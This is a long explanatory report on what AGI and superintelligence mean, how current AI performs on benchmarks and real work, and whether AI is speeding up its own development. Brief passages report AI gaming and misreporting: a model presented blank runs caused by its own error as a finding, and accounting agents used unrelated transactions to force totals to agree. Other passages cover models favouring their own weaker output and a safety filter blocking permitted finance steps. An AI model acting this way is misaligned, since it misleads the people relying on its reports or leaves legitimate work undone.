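*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), by Goldfeder, Wyder, the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun and others, argues that human intelligence is not general in any meaningful way. The paper argues that evolution made people good at what survival required. People find walking easy and chess hard, while for computers it is the other way round, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but programs on ordinary computers play far better, so on this account he is good only compared with other people, who are all bad at chess.

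Goldfeder and colleagues want a definition of AI's goal to be achievable, consistent and measurable, and they find that none of the popular definitions of AGI meets all three criteria. They reject OpenAI's definition as inconsistent because it covers only economically valuable work, which is not general, and as unmeasurable because the list of such work keeps growing.

They propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" instead. Such a system could learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and to do useful tasks that people cannot. They would measure it by how fast it learns. They do not define "useful".

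This still leaves room for superintelligence, since a system that could learn to beat people at everything they do would meet Bostrom's definition once it had done the learning. LeCun and his co-authors expect separate specialists, such as one AI to fold proteins and another to fold laundry, but DeepMind's definition allows a superintelligence to be a collective. The chess example also supports the concept of superintelligence, because if the best human player is objectively bad at chess, there is a lot of room above the human level.

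The argument does show that "general" is a poor description of people. Goldfeder and colleagues respond to the charge of quibbling by arguing that the words a field uses for its goal matter, because researchers who think people are general may aim only to imitate them. That is a fair warning, but a machine that surpassed people at nearly everything would be just as powerful whatever it was called.

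### The no-free-lunch theorem

The specialisation argument also rests on the no-free-lunch theorem, the result that no learning method beats another when performance is averaged evenly over all possible problems. David Wolpert proved a well-known version in 1996.

An example with four invoices shows why. Each invoice is either genuine or false, so there are 16 possible sets of correct answers. A program sees the answers for three invoices and has to guess the fourth. Any three answers fit exactly two of the 16 sets, one in which the fourth invoice is genuine and one in which it is false. If both sets count equally, any guess is right half the time.

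*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proves a general version by the same kind of counting. Suppose there are *n* cases with *k* possible answers each, and the learner has seen *m* of them. The number of answer sets that still fit is *k* to the power of *n* − *m*. For any unseen case, the share of those sets that agree with the learner's guess is

$$\frac{k^{\,n-m-1}}{k^{\,n-m}} = \frac{1}{k}$$

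That is exactly what blind guessing would achieve.

Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that no system can be good at everything computable. They add that a system with finite energy would have almost none for each task if it had to learn infinitely many. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes further and argues that "general learning" means nothing until someone specifies which tasks count and how much, and that a learner is then general only with respect to those tasks.

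That conclusion is correct, but it requires only that the range of tasks be specified, and that range could be very wide. *From Performance to Understanding* (2025), a paper on algorithms that search for the best solution to a problem, notes that some of these algorithms can do better than others once the class of problems is restricted.

The theorem also applies to every learner, so it doesn't count against AI in particular. On the same average, a person who learns from experience does no better than one who ignores it, and AlphaFold's learning method does no better than random guessing.

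An example that Legg and Hutter use for another purpose shows the problem with averaging evenly over all possible games. A man lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or no?" about each in turn, handing over the note only if the answer is yes. By the thirteenth note, a sensible person says yes every time, but in this game the man shoots anyone who says yes to the thirteenth. An even average gives this game as much weight as the one in which he just hands over the money, although nobody acts as if the two were equally likely.

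### Real problems are not evenly spread

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) measure how far real problems are from that even spread. They use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data, which is also the measure behind the Legg-Hutter weights. The chance that a random string of bits can be produced by a program at least 21 bits shorter than the string is below one in a million. Real data is more compressible, and the researchers used trained neural networks to compress the correct labels of many tables and image collections.

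Researchers rearranged tables, including data on airline delays, into pictures and trained networks designed for photographs on them. The tables had no spatial pattern, but the networks still learned from them. GPT-3, an early large language model, favoured simple number sequences over complicated ones, and so did untrained language models with random parameters.

One learner that prefers simple patterns can therefore do well at problems that have little else in common. The Legg-Hutter measure also favors simplicity by giving simpler environments more weight, so some agents are better than others under that measure. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* objects to Occam's razor. Goldblum and colleagues partly answer this objection by testing actual datasets, but people tend to collect data where they expect to find a pattern.

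Learning still has limits when the data is uneven. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) proves a version of the theorem for such data. But the number of examples needed then depends on how widely the data is spread, and can be far smaller than the number of possible cases.

A superintelligence has to beat people, which it can do without beating every specialised program. A specialist may still beat a generalist at the specialist's own task, and Goldfeder and colleagues point out that training one network on conflicting tasks can make it worse at them. But a general system that lost every game to Stockfish could still defeat Carlsen, and it could run Stockfish whenever it needed to win. The theorem rules out a machine that is best at every conceivable problem, but neither Bostrom nor DeepMind requires that of a superintelligence.

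### LeCun against Hassabis

LeCun had already made the specialisation argument on a podcast in December 2025, saying "there is no such thing as general intelligence". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Elon Musk sided with Hassabis.

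Hassabis accepted that, under the no-free-lunch theorem, any finite system must specialise to some degree. But he argued that brains and today's large AI models are roughly Turing machines, which can in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. LeCun had said that people are bad at chess because they cannot hold enough possible moves in memory. Hassabis found it more remarkable that people had invented chess, along with science and the Boeing 747, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

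In their 2026 paper, LeCun and his co-authors answered that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, and so can handle only a tiny share of possible problems. LeCun has illustrated this with vision. If the eye sends the brain a million signals that are each on or off, there are 2 to the power of 1,000,000 possible patterns. The number of ways to sort those patterns into two groups is

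$$2^{2^{1{,}000{,}000}}$$

No brain could learn more than a minute fraction of these ways of sorting, but nearly all of them are random, and nobody would ever want to learn them. Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines is no better, because an old desktop computer could also compute anything computable if it had unlimited time and memory. His point about the 747 is much stronger, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim in LeCun's paper that people adapt well only within the range of tasks they evolved for.

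The quarrel is a poor guide to when AI will match people. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026, Hassabis and LeCun both said at Davos that large language models were not a path to human-level intelligence. By May, according to The Decoder, Hassabis was saying that humanity was in the foothills of the singularity. LeCun still suggested that language models weren't intelligent, because real intelligence means solving new problems without training for them.

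### A word that sells

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of Tesla and SpaceX replaced "AI" with "superintelligence" on earnings calls in autumn 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as 'superintelligence'*, which cites CNBC. The change costs a company nothing and makes the same products sound far grander.

Definitions can also serve a company's interests in contracts and lawsuits. Fletcher and Khan note that the $100 billion profit test in Microsoft's contract with OpenAI may have rewarded delay or vagueness about what the models could do. In his lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk claimed that GPT-4, a 2023 model, was already a form of AGI.

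*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that the term "AGI" also harms research. Because everyone uses it, people assume they share a goal when they do not. The paper lists eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, including the variety of tasks a system can do and its success on data it has not seen. When a company advertises a system for everything, the system is also hard to test, because engineers need to know the conditions in which it is supposed to work.

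Meanwhile, concrete failures get less attention. Some photo software mistook Black people for gorillas in 2015 and was still doing so more than eight years later. Organisations use AI to predict crime and choose job applicants without good evidence that it works. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to pursue many specific goals and to let the people affected help choose them. In auditing, a specific goal might be to miss fewer than five risky contracts in a thousand. An audit firm can check whether a tool meets that goal, but it can't use "progress towards AGI" to decide whether to rely on the tool.

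They also consider the reply that researchers could simply define AGI better, and they credit Morris and colleagues with a serious attempt, but they still want to drop AGI as a goal. The words "intelligence" and "general" raise expectations so high, they argue, that a careful definition won't stop the hype.

This is a good argument against organising a whole field around AGI, and it applies equally to superintelligence. It does not show that nobody can build such a system. If several companies are trying to build one, regulators need a word for it.

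### Which uses could be tested

In June 2026, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared the pursuit of superintelligence to driving to a region with vague borders. The direction is clear from far away, but disputes about where the region begins grow as the driver gets closer. Someone driving from Rome to the Alps knows to go north, even though nobody can say exactly where the Alps start.

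The comparison is a good answer to the objection that a vague border makes a concept useless. It also fits the arguments of September 2026 over whether AGI had arrived. But people would argue much the same way over an empty slogan, so the disputes are not evidence that AI is close. The comparison also assumes that all progress leads towards the same region, but AI could improve at proofs for years without getting much better at managing people.

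How vague the border is depends on whose definition one uses.

| Use of the term | Whether a test could settle it |
|---|---|
| "AGI has arrived", or "superintelligence" as a new name for AI | No, unless the speaker says what would count |
| Super AI as a self-aware, conscious machine | Not now, because there is no agreed test for consciousness |
| The Legg-Hutter score | Only roughly, because nobody can compute it exactly |
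| Superhuman adaptable intelligence | Partly; learning speed is measurable, but "useful" is undefined |
| OpenAI's AGI, which outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Yes, once someone lists the work and sets a pass mark |
| DeepMind's superintelligence, which outperforms huge groups of experts | Yes in principle, on problems chosen in advance |

A test of DeepMind's definition could use problems that whole fields have already failed to solve. Specialists in many fields would list problems that large groups had worked on for ten years without success, and a referee would pick 60 at random. Suppose a system solved all 60 within a year. A system able to solve only 95% of the list would manage that less than 5% of the time:

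$$0.95^{60} \approx 0.046$$

Passing the test would be strong evidence that the system could solve more than 95% of the problems on the list. A failure would be harder to interpret, since some of the problems may have no solution. Work such as running a hospital would need a different test, because nobody can check it like a proof. Someone would also have to choose which fields to list, which is both a technical choice and a judgement about what matters.

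## Whether the best current systems are still narrow

Accountants often read that all existing AI is narrow, including language models. In *Superintelligence*, an explainer for the accountancy body ICAEW, Odysseos (2025) accepts that chatbots can look like AGI but argues that they are narrow because they lack understanding and have one main task, which is to generate content from statistical patterns. She wrote this in October 2025, but better models do not automatically refute her argument, because both reasons are about how language models work.

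The "one task" argument is mistaken because a system that produces one kind of output can still solve many kinds of problems. An auditor mostly produces documents, but has to know about leases, tax and people to write them. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that language may be an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader ability. In people, language is a separate faculty, and someone who loses it to brain damage may still play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas sees no such clean separation in language models. These models can also use other programs for things they do badly.

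Whether models understand anything is harder to test directly. But if they only repeated patterns, they should fail at problems whose answers are not in their training data, so problems that nobody had solved before are a good test.

### Proofs of famous conjectures

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about how the prime numbers are spread out. Mathematicians have a smooth formula, Li(*x*), that estimates how many primes there are below a number *x*. The error in that estimate depends on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, the points where the function equals zero. Each zero that matters here has a coordinate, called its real part, between 0 and 1. If none of these coordinates is above θ, then

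$$|\pi(x) - \mathrm{Li}(x)| \le C\,x^{\theta}\log x$$

Here π(*x*) is the number of primes below *x*, and *C* is a constant. Under the Riemann hypothesis, all these zeros are at exactly ½, which makes θ as small as possible. When *x* is a trillion, *x* to the power of ½ is a million, while *x* to the power of 0.9 is about 63 billion.

AI made progress on the Riemann hypothesis three times between August and November 2026. First, an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased version of Claude to prove it. Claude failed, but it raised the share of zeros proved to lie where the hypothesis predicts from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. In October, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported an AI proof of a weaker version, in which θ only has to be some number below 1. Human experts have since analyzed that proof.

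The full result came on 20 November, when the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He published the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, it ran to 17 million lines, likely more than all the Lean code people have ever written. A day later, independent mathematicians announced that several Lean checkers had accepted it. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) explains that such checkers confirm that each step follows from the ones before, so experts mainly have to confirm that the statement proved is the Riemann hypothesis.

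Alpöge worked with Claude throughout, though *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes him as writing that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". That remark is little evidence of who had the early ideas. The proof is strong evidence of what an expert can do with a frontier model, but weaker evidence of what the model could have done alone.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a cleaner case. It concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle in which one has to set *n* switches on or off so as to meet a list of conditions, each offering three ways to meet it. There are 2 to the power of *n* settings to try. The hypothesis was that on the hardest puzzles, the running time *T* of any method must satisfy

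$$T(n) \ge 2^{cn}$$

for some fixed number *c* above zero. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a method whose exponent grows more slowly than that. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input. OpenAI's refutation, released in the same month, came with a Lean proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). People had posed the question and they tidied up the answer, but a machine found the method.

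People did even less on each problem in OpenAI's bulk release. The company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). On 6 October, it posted 722 of the model's manuscripts, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. That is fewer than one in ten of the problems the model was given, but still a very large number of open problems. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 45% of the papers came with proofs a computer can check. McBurnett downloaded those proofs and confirmed that they were internally consistent, although he did not understand any of them.

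Some philosophers deny that work like this counts as mathematics. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof has to be something people can share, understand and learn from. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

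That is a loss for mathematicians, but it does not support the claim that the models only repeat patterns. The Riemann hypothesis is true whether or not anyone can follow the proof, and no training data contained it. The failed write-up does show a different weakness, since a person who had found a proof could explain the main idea to a colleague over lunch.

The larger problem is that different systems produced these results. In September, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the standard equations of fluid motion are, in the words of Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, "fatally flawed". That model was more capable than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI used only to formalise and check the result. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that when abilities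 are spread over several systems, no one system has them all. A narrow AI could also excel at mathematics while being useless at other tasks. To show that a system is general, one has to test the same system on very different tasks.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small, turn-based games that come with no instructions. A player has to work out the rules, the goal and a plan by trying things. The games rely only on basic notions that people have without special training.

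Models did very poorly on ARC-AGI-3 in spring 2026. GPT-5.5, released in April, scored 0.43%, and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

In the standard setup, the model carries only its written notes from one move to the next. The other setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that earlier work remains available.

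| Reasoning effort | Score with notes only | Score with reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The headline scores come from different effort levels, but the gap is nearly as wide when the levels match. At maximum effort, the model scores 62.7% with notes only and 98.6% with its reasoning preserved. With notes only, more effort mostly helps, perhaps because the model has to work out the game again at every turn. With its reasoning preserved, the model does about as well at every effort level. It also used 49% fewer tokens, the units of text that a model processes, on the games that both setups solved.

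OpenAI had found the same thing with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Enabling those two features tripled its score, according to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game where no frontier model had got past the first level with the official setup, Sol completed all six levels with the features enabled.

A company would run the model with its memory features on, so 99.9% is the better guide to what Astra can do in practice. But the lower score shows that the model is not very good at deciding what it will need to remember, a weakness the memory features hide. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed on notes alone.

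With its reasoning preserved and effort set to maximum, Astra also needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. About 500 members of the public had tried the games, and the baseline was the median number of moves among those who finished a level. ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more attempts than people even when it succeeded. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, complained to Musser that a truly intelligent system would not have to consume the whole internet. Astra was trained on vast amounts of text, but it learned these games from less experience than most people need.

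This is very hard to reconcile with the idea that the model is narrow in the way a chess engine is, since Stockfish cannot play a game whose rules nobody has given it. Still, the rules of these games never change, the same move always has the same effect, and each level has a definite end. Real work is rarely like that, which is partly why ARC Prize does not call Astra an AGI.

### Work that an employer would accept

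In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and the design of experiments. Each model received a workspace, a Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

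In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), graders scored AI models' work using the checklist they would apply to a colleague's. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to AI. The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. If a person had submitted any of the models' work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision.

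Models tend to pick up the easier items on the checklist, so a score of 65% does not mean that they can do 65% of the job. For instance, they proposed promising research directions but had trouble turning them into useful experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned nothing, then presented these blanks as a key finding about the models it was testing. A careful junior researcher might also set the limit too low but would probably look into the blanks before writing them up. In another task, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's graphic style.

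Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* how Epoch repeated the exercise with six newer models in November. None met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 82%, although the two score roughly the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. But two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to pick out the most important results. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

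That preference may be the most serious finding, because it means a firm cannot fix the other faults just by asking the model to check itself. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, describes a similar problem. He asked Fable 5.2 to turn a notoriously hard 1941 poetry course into something enjoyable. The model produced accurate research that would have taken people months, but presented it as a joyless website with tests. After he complained, it made a children's game with bells. It fixed each problem in minutes once he had pointed it out, but noticed none of them by itself.

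Epoch's test is small, and it is harsh in requiring systems to get everything right in one attempt without help. Few new employees would manage that, since they normally ask questions and revise their drafts. The standard also reflects the high expectations of a single research group. But it is not impossible to meet. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

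Results on freelance work are similar and cover more tasks. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real projects worth $144,000 in total, from architectural drawings to audio and data analysis. Human judges compare the AI's result with a professional's and decide whether a paying client would accept it. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index came out. Eight months later, Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, or 16.1%, according to The Decoder. That is a rise from about 6 projects to about 38, but the work still fell short of a professional's on about 200 projects. The models in that test are older than those in Epoch's November study, though.

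### Accountants' tasks

GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, covers 44 occupations, including accountants and auditors. Graders compare a model's spreadsheet, memo or presentation with an expert's. Some of the tasks are public, so a developer can prepare for them, deliberately or not. Mercor, a company that sells data and evaluations to AI developers, wrote additional tasks and kept them private.

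| Model | Score on public GDPval tasks | Score on Mercor's version | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 |
| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 |

Every model did worse on the private tasks, and Fable 5 went from last place to first. Harder tasks might explain the drop but probably wouldn't reorder the models so much, so some of the public scores seem to reflect familiarity with the test. Mercor benefits commercially from showing that public tests are unreliable, but the pattern is plausible. An audit firm should put more weight on the lower, private scores.

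Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed GDPval and two similar tests and found the tasks too self-contained to show that AI could automate a whole profession. In the tests, someone has already decided what needs doing and gathered the files. In a real audit, finding out that a lease exists may be harder than accounting for it. GDPval's overall score also averages results across 44 occupations, so a model could do well overall and badly at accounting.

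AutomationBench comes closer to the routine work of a finance department. According to EvalScope, a toolkit for running AI benchmarks, it has 600 public tasks, 100 of them in finance, which models carry out in 47 simulated business programs. A task counts as complete only if the final state of those programs passes every check. For example, a model asked to record an invoice, schedule the payment and notify the supplier would fail if it did all three but entered the wrong due date.

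OpenAI reports a score of 41.4% for GPT-6 Astra. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 31.4% on Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, but that figure reflects caution as well as skill, because a safety filter blocked steps in so many tasks that another model, Opus 5, had to help with about 40% of them. When a filter blocks a task such as a payment run, the business still needs someone to finish it.

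One of the newest tests is GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November 2026. It contains 206 tasks that specialist companies helped write, in 11 fields including finance, law and chip design. SemiAnalysis chose fields in which it expects the best models to be most valuable, so GDPx does not represent the whole economy. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but was bad at software engineering.

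### How bookkeeping errors build up

Bookkeeping is harder than most of these tests because each month starts from the balances of the last. If a company pays £12,000 in January for a year's insurance, the bookkeeper should record £1,000 as a cost each month and carry the rest forward. An AI agent that charges the whole sum to January understates that month's profit by £11,000 and overstates profit by £1,000 in each of the next 11 months. Comparing the books with the bank statement would not reveal the mistake, because £12,000 did leave the account.

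The start-up Penrose built AccountingBench in 2025 to test models on this kind of work by having them close a real software company's books month after month. The best models stayed close to a human accountant's figures at first, but their errors accumulated, and some models used unrelated transactions to make the totals agree. Developers have since replaced all of the models tested, so the result is more useful for showing how such work goes wrong than for estimating current error rates.

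Newer models face this problem too, and it is worse than in a 20-step audit job. At 99% accuracy per step and with independent errors, an agent's chance of getting 100 steps right is only

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

To have a 95% chance of completing the same 100 steps without an error, the system could make only about one error in 2,000 steps, which is a twentieth of the error rate at 99% accuracy.

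Checks can provide much of the needed reliability instead. If a reviewer catches and corrects nine errors in ten before the next step, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of a perfect run rises to about 90%. People routinely rely on such checks, since no bookkeeper is right at every step either. But the reviewer must be good at spotting the errors the agent makes. A second copy of the same model may miss the error in the insurance entry, particularly if it shares the preference for its own work that Epoch observed.

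Real errors are not independent. An agent that misunderstands prepaid insurance will get it wrong every time, while one that understands it may never make that mistake. The firm would then see fewer kinds of error than the formula suggests, but the same error might appear in every client's books.

### Narrow, general or uneven

The best models are no longer narrow. GPT-6 Astra can learn unfamiliar games, formalise a proof and do parts of a researcher's job without engineers rebuilding it for each task. The journal-entry detector that auditors use is still narrow, so an explainer for accountants that groups the two together hides the difference that matters most to a firm choosing between them.

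"General" accurately describes the breadth of the best current systems but overstates their level of ability. Mollick uses a limited definition of AGI, an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He calls Fable 5.2 "almost" that, or "Jagged AGI". When he asked it to launch a business, it screened 22 ideas, read the public agendas of 201 local governments and designed a service that would tell equipment suppliers about upcoming parks and water projects. He would have been impressed if his MBA students had produced the plan, but he stopped the experiment before finding out whether the model could run the company.

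Mollick and Epoch disagree less than it seems, because Mollick judged whether the results were impressive and Epoch judged whether it could use them unchanged. The same piece of work can be impressive and still need changes. On Morris and colleagues' grid, Fable 5.2 probably reaches the level of a typical skilled adult on most well-specified computer tasks, but there is much less reason to think it reaches that level on whole jobs.

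"Uneven" is therefore the most informative word for these systems, and their strengths and weaknesses vary by model. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch's mathematics index but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering. The models do best where the goal is clear and something outside the model can check the result, as in Lean proofs and games with a definite end. They do worst at deciding what is worth doing and noticing when finished work is poor.

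This explanation is incomplete because some clear-cut tasks remain difficult. In the strategy video game Slay the Spire, it is clear whether a player has won. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra wins 98% of runs at the basic difficulty. At the hardest difficulty, it wins 17% and the best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, wins 20%, while top human players win an estimated 85%. Six months earlier, though, frontier models could hardly beat the game.

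### The remaining distance to superintelligence

No single number gives the distance from an uneven system to superintelligence, because each definition measures something different.

| Definition of superintelligence | Where the best systems meet it | What they still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues: better than every person at a wide range of tasks | some open problems in mathematics and computer science | a win over the best people in most other fields, and even in some video games |
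| Bostrom's general definition: far better than people in virtually all fields | parts of mathematics | a large lead, or any lead, in most professional work |
| Bostrom's speed superintelligence: everything a human mind can do, much faster | many writing, coding and research tasks | the tasks that models cannot yet do at any speed |
| DeepMind: reliably better than tens of thousands of coordinated experts on virtually any problem | perhaps a few famous conjectures | reliability, and nearly every problem outside mathematics and computing |

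Astra would be a speed superintelligence if it could do everything people do, only faster. Ben Goertzel told Musser that he could do everything Astra does, but more slowly, so the speed definition may look the closest to being met. But the models in Epoch's tests could not design an informative experiment as well as Epoch's staff can, however quickly they worked.

Measured against DeepMind's definition, the Riemann hypothesis is an impressive single case. Mathematicians had worked on it for 167 years, far longer than the ten years the definition gives its experts. It is still not an exact match, because Claude had a mathematician's help and could draw on research published after 2010, which the imaginary experts could not. OpenAI's bulk release shows that the models are far from solving "virtually any problem" even in mathematics, their best subject. OpenAI chose to publish results for fewer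 than one in ten of the problems the model received.

Most of the remaining gap is in breadth and reliability, and more proofs, however deep, would do little to close it. A model that passed every item on Epoch's checklist or kept a company's books correctly for a year would be better evidence of progress, but it would only match competent staff. To meet Bostrom's definition, it would have to far outperform the best people at such work, as well as in medicine, engineering, management and nearly everything else.

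## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

The best current systems fall well short of superintelligence, so reaching it quickly probably requires AI to speed up AI research. DeepMind's other three routes look slower. Scaling at a steady pace brings steady gains, breakthroughs in methods are unpredictable, and a collective of AI copies needs members that are already as good as experts. Recursive improvement could speed up all three, because AI systems doing research could plan better training runs, look for new methods and fix the weaknesses that the copies share. Without it, superintelligence might still arrive, but there would be little reason to expect it within months of AGI.

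### A model with two opposing effects

Better AI can do more research, but each improvement also takes more research than the last because researchers find the easy ideas first. A simple model shows how much depends on which effect is stronger. If *A* is the quality of AI, its growth rate is

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = k\,A^{\,a-b}$$

The left side is the percentage growth rate of *A*, and *k* sets the starting speed. The number *a* is the return to research effort, meaning how much more research a better AI gets done, and *b* measures how fast ideas get harder to find.

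Suppose *a* is 1, so an AI that is twice as good does twice as much research. If *b* is 0.7, the next doubling of quality needs about 1.62 times (2^0.7) as much research as the last one. The AI now works twice as fast, so the doubling takes 0.81 times as long, or about 19% less time. If *b* is 1.3, the next doubling needs 2.46 times as much research and takes about 23% longer. The table assumes the first doubling takes a year.

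| | *b* = 0.7 | *b* = 1 | *b* = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 10 months | 1 year | 15 months |
| Tenth doubling | 8 weeks | 1 year | 6.5 years |
| All ten doublings | 4.7 years | 10 years | 30 years |

Ten doublings make *A* about a thousand times larger. In the first column, the doubling time shrinks so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into 5.3 years. In the last column, AI also improves itself, but more and more slowly, so recursive improvement does not guarantee an explosion.

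These values are only illustrations, and the model leaves out a lot. Its most important assumption is that computing power is never a bottleneck, so faster researchers can always test their ideas. It also assumes that AI does all the research, that *a* and *b* stay constant, and that one number can describe AI's quality, although real systems are better at some tasks than others. Nobody has measured *a* or *b* for AI that does all its own research, because no such AI exists yet.

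### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence on today's systems comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and they held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of AI models for the work.

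Anthropic showed METR data that AI companies normally keep secret, including measurements from different stages of training, the computing power used in each area of training, benchmark scores for unreleased models, analyses of how much AI speeds up the staff, and forecasts of a future model's results. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes this list from METR. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR also saw staffing figures and employee surveys but did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

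METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

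The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace under other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4. METR suggests the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would presumably exaggerate the later speed-up, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

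Newer internal results from unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz thinks these results rule out the view that Anthropic made one big jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace, though he accepts that this was a valid reading of the public models alone. He also reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that the researchers' expectations biased their findings.

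METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, but it thinks factors other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025.

Outsiders cannot check the reasoning behind the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted it. Anthropic's agreement with METR let it remove any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this information could help other AI developers speed up. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too. Readers therefore have to take on trust the two findings that matter most for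 recursive improvement. Even METR, which saw the full data, found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### A threshold that Anthropic met by expectation

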